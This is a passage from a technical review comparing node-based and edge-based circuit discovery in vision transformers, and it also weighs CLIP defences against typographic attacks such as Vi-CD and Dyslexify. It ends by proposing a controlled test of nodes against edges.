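| Neuron paths (Wang and colleagues) | No | No | No | No |
| Concept connectome (Kowal and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, by a significance test | No | Only within a combined effect |
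| Feature circuits (Kim and colleagues) | Yes | No, selects features by their links | No | No |
| Certified Circuits (Anani and colleagues) | No | No | No | No |
| Vi-CD (Żukowska and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes, one at a time | Yes |

The objection holds for neuron paths, the vision experiments with Certified Circuits, and the older methods that picked out the most important filters for each class. These methods produce lists of nodes that would be the same for P and Q.

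Cross-layer attribution scores the links between neurons, but it uses these scores only to choose neurons. It would score the link from $a$ to $h$ as 1 in P and 0 in Q. If set to select two neurons per layer, it would still return the same four nodes for both networks. The difference in wiring appears in the scores, which Rajaram and colleagues draw as lines of different thickness in their diagrams.

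The objection that neuron-level methods leave out the flow of information is wrong for kernel pruning, because the kernels that Hamblin and colleagues selected are edges. Pruning them also separated the functions of a polysemantic channel, four years before Vi-CD.

The objection is also too broad because several methods, such as the concept connectome, do score links, though they do little to test them. Żukowska and colleagues describe cross-layer attribution as based on "functional connectivity across layers", shortly before saying that such approaches don't explicitly model connections. They don't discuss *Granular Concept Circuits* or Kim and colleagues' feature circuits, both from 2025.

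*PURE* shows that scoring nodes can be equivalent to scoring edges. It scores only the neurons in the layer below a single target neuron. Each of these has one link to the target, so the neuron's score is also the link's score. The two scores can differ only when there are several targets or several layers.

The argument does hold in a narrower form, because none of the earlier vision methods in the table tests individual connections in the residual stream, including those that skip layers. Based on the architecture, 1,596 of the 2,041 edges (78%) in Vi-CD's graph of ViT-B skip at least one whole layer. A method that links only neighbouring layers can at best detect such a connection indirectly, as a feature that seems to persist from one layer to the next. How much this matters depends on how many of these edges the model relies on for a given class. Anyone with the Vi-CD circuits could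 check this by counting how many layers the selected edges span.

### What the Vi-CD experiments compare

Żukowska and colleagues compared Vi-CD only with other methods that select edges from the same graph. Without a comparison to a good node method, their results can't show that edges give a better account than nodes.

Such a comparison is possible because a node circuit can be expressed in edges, by including every connection between the selected nodes. If a program kept 21 of the graph's 158 nodes, including the input and output and at most one head per layer, the circuit would have 210 edges. That is about 10% of the graph, roughly the upper limit for the small circuits that Vi-CD found in ViT-B. Nobody has reported how accurate a node circuit of that size would be.

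Steering the circuit's edges protected CLIP from typographic attacks much more effectively than steering random edges. This looks like better evidence, but the program may be changing each sender's whole output. If so, the edges are used only to choose which senders to steer.

If so, the random control is also less well matched than it seems. It contains as many edges as the circuit, but those edges may start from a different number of components. A random 10% of the edges in this graph would involve, on average, about 105 of the 157 possible senders, while a circuit of the same size could use far fewer. A better control would keep the circuit's senders and change only their receivers. The new connections should protect CLIP less well if the program steers each edge separately, and should make no difference if it changes the whole output.

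Vi-CD's nodes are also very large, since a whole MLP block counts as one. Suppose the block in layer 5 sends information about both stripes and grass to the block in layer 8. If the stripes matter for "zebra", Vi-CD keeps the edge, but the circuit doesn't show which of the two the model used. When two channels are labelled, by contrast, the labels suggest what the kernel between them carries. Vi-CD's experiments also can't demonstrate the advantage for polysemantic neurons, because no node in its graph is a neuron.

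### A defence that selects attention heads

A node method has been used against typographic attacks, which are also one of Vi-CD's tasks. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) defended CLIP by disabling a small set of attention heads. They call this set a circuit, although it contains no edges.

To find out when the written word reaches the class token, they first trained a simple classifier at each layer to identify the word from the token's vector. Accuracy was low in early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network, and passed 99% at the end in every model. Information about the object built up much more gradually. The attention layers generally added information to the class token, while the MLP blocks tended to make that information harder to read, so they looked for the cause among the attention heads.

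To find heads that read text, they added words to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and gave each head $i$ the score

$$T_i = \sum_x \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_{i,t}(x)}{\sum_t A_{i,t}(x)}$$

where $A_{i,t}(x)$ is the attention that the class token pays to patch $t$ of image $x$ through head $i$. If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the patches and 0.45 of that falls on text, the image adds 0.75 to the score. The remaining 0.4 goes to the class token itself, and the score ignores it.

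The program then goes through the heads from the highest score to the lowest. It adds a head to the set only if disabling that head improves accuracy on attacked images. It stops when accuracy on ordinary images has fallen by one percentage point or when ten heads in a row have brought no improvement. Disabling a head means zeroing what it adds to the class token while leaving what it adds to the image patches unchanged.

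In ViT-B, the program selected 8 of the 144 heads. Accuracy on attacked images from ImageNet-100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, rose from 46.9% to 66.8%, and accuracy on clean images rose from 74.4% to 75.0%. Across five model sizes, the gain on attacked images ranged from 16.7 to 22.1 points, and no model lost more than 0.7 points on clean ones. The defence also raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points on photographs of real objects with handwritten notes attached.

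Hufe and colleagues also varied the selected heads' attention to the image patches. When attention was higher, the written word determined the answer more often. This is direct evidence that the heads carry information about the word from the patches to the class token. So a method that selects nodes can show where in the image information comes from and which position it reaches. Vi-CD doesn't distinguish between positions, because each of its edges covers all of them. But Dyslexify doesn't show which earlier components put information about the word into the patches, or which later ones read it from the class token.

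The two studies seem to disagree about where text processing happens. Dyslexify's highest-scoring heads are all in the second half of the network, whereas steering Vi-CD's edges in early layers weakened the attacks. They could both be right if early layers combine strokes into letters and words at the patches, and later heads copy the result to the class token. Vi-CD's steering acts on every position, so it could interrupt the first stage, which Dyslexify's scores don't measure.

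### Why the two defences are hard to compare

Under attack with large text, Vi-CD's steering raised accuracy by 15.3 points, compared with 19.9 for Dyslexify in ViT-B. These gains recovered 69% and 73% of the accuracy that the attack had removed. The similarity between these percentages means little, because almost everything else about the experiments differs.

Żukowska and colleagues asked CLIP to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while Hufe and colleagues used 100. Vi-CD needs a separate circuit for each attack word, and the experiments covered 13 words known to work well as attacks. Dyslexify uses one set of heads for every word, and the attacks used the names of other classes in the dataset. The Vi-CD results are for the defence strength that prevents 90% of successful attacks, whereas Dyslexify sets its strength by limiting the loss of ordinary accuracy.

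Hufe and colleagues report two more results that would be useful to have for Vi-CD. The first is how much their defence, Dyslexify, impairs reading. When CLIP had to recognise a printed word from a short list, accuracy in ViT-B fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. The second is a comparison with a simple program that finds text in the image and blurs it. Blurring beat Dyslexify on attacked images in all five models, by 1.7 points in ViT-B and 10.8 in the much larger ViT-G. Hufe and colleagues fairly reply that blurring has to run on every image and explains nothing about the model. But because blurring works without any account of the circuit, a successful defence is only modest evidence for a particular account.

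In November 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues published a fairer comparison of defences in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They tested several methods, though not Vi-CD, on the same five CLIP models and the same images. Their own method also selects heads. It learns a separate dictionary of features for each head in the last fifth of the layers, then looks for heads with text features in one of two ways.

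One way to tell text features from object features is to collect the images that activate a feature and use CLIP to measure how similar they are to each other. Images that activate an object feature tend to look alike, while those that activate a text feature may have only the writing in common. The other way is to calculate whether more attention to patches with text would strengthen the feature. In the selected heads, the program makes the class token attend only to itself, so those heads pass it no information from the patches.

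These are the average accuracies over the five models, in percent. The last three columns are for photographs with real handwritten notes, from three different datasets:

| Method | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Heads chosen by image similarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
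| Heads chosen by effect of attention to text | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |

The new selections did better on two of the three attack datasets and about equally well on PAINT, with a slightly larger loss on clean images. Dyslexify's original results, obtained by using more data to choose the heads, were better than those in the table, and on PAINT they were better than those of both new selections. Liu and colleagues also tried disabling a selected head only when its output was unusually large for an image without text. With heads chosen by image similarity, this reduced the loss on clean images from 1.0 to 0.2 points but lowered performance on the three attack datasets by two to six points.

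None of these methods scores the connections between heads, yet they keep improving. This suggests that, for this task, a better idea of what each head does may help as much as knowing how the heads connect. But nobody has run Vi-CD on the same models and images, so we can't conclude that the connections are unimportant.

### Looking inside an edge

Żukowska and colleagues suggest searching for interpretable neurons inside each edge rather than replacing neurons with edges. They expect this to explain more than either approach alone.

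This is fairly simple for edges that start at an MLP block, because each of the block's 3,072 hidden neurons adds its own term to the output that the edge carries. A program could replace one term with its value from the painted-out photograph and send the result only along that edge. In the earlier example, this would show whether the block in layer 8 uses the stripes or the grass.

The amount of computation is manageable if Vi-CD runs first. Only 144 of the 2,041 edges start at an MLP block. If a circuit kept 14 of them, there would be about 43,000 combinations of neuron and edge to test. Testing each one on 128 images would take 5.5 million passes through the model, about as many as 20 ordinary Vi-CD searches. Edges from attention heads are harder to test because a head has no hidden neurons of this kind. Learned features, like those that Liu and colleagues extract from each head, could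 be used instead of neurons, with the usual risk that the dictionary misrepresents what the head computes.

### A fair test of nodes against edges

To find out whether the wiring adds anything, researchers could compare four circuits for the same class in the same vision transformer:

1. the edges that Vi-CD selects;
2. the same nodes with every connection between them;
3. the same nodes with the same number of connections, chosen at random but still linking every node to the input and the output;
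4. a circuit from a node search, which patches each component's whole output in turn and keeps every connection between the components that matter.

All four circuits should use the same painted-out photographs for whatever lies outside the circuit. The test images should also include other classes. The fourth circuit should have about as many edges as the first, and both searches should get the same amount of computation. One pass of the node search tests only 156 components, so it could use about 13 times as many images as Vi-CD.

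If the first circuit is as accurate as the second, the connections that Vi-CD left out weren't needed. If the third is clearly worse than the first, the particular wiring matters, as it does for telling P from Q. If the fourth does as well as the first, searching by edges has no advantage in accuracy, though it may still add to the description.

Besides accuracy, researchers could compare how well edges and nodes work for removing a behaviour, because the example with the shared neuron suggests that edges should be most useful there. They could cut corgi edges in one copy of the full model and remove corgi nodes in another, until accuracy on corgis falls by the same amount in both. If Żukowska and colleagues are right that edges separate jobs that share a component, cutting edges should reduce accuracy on revolvers and other classes less than removing nodes does.
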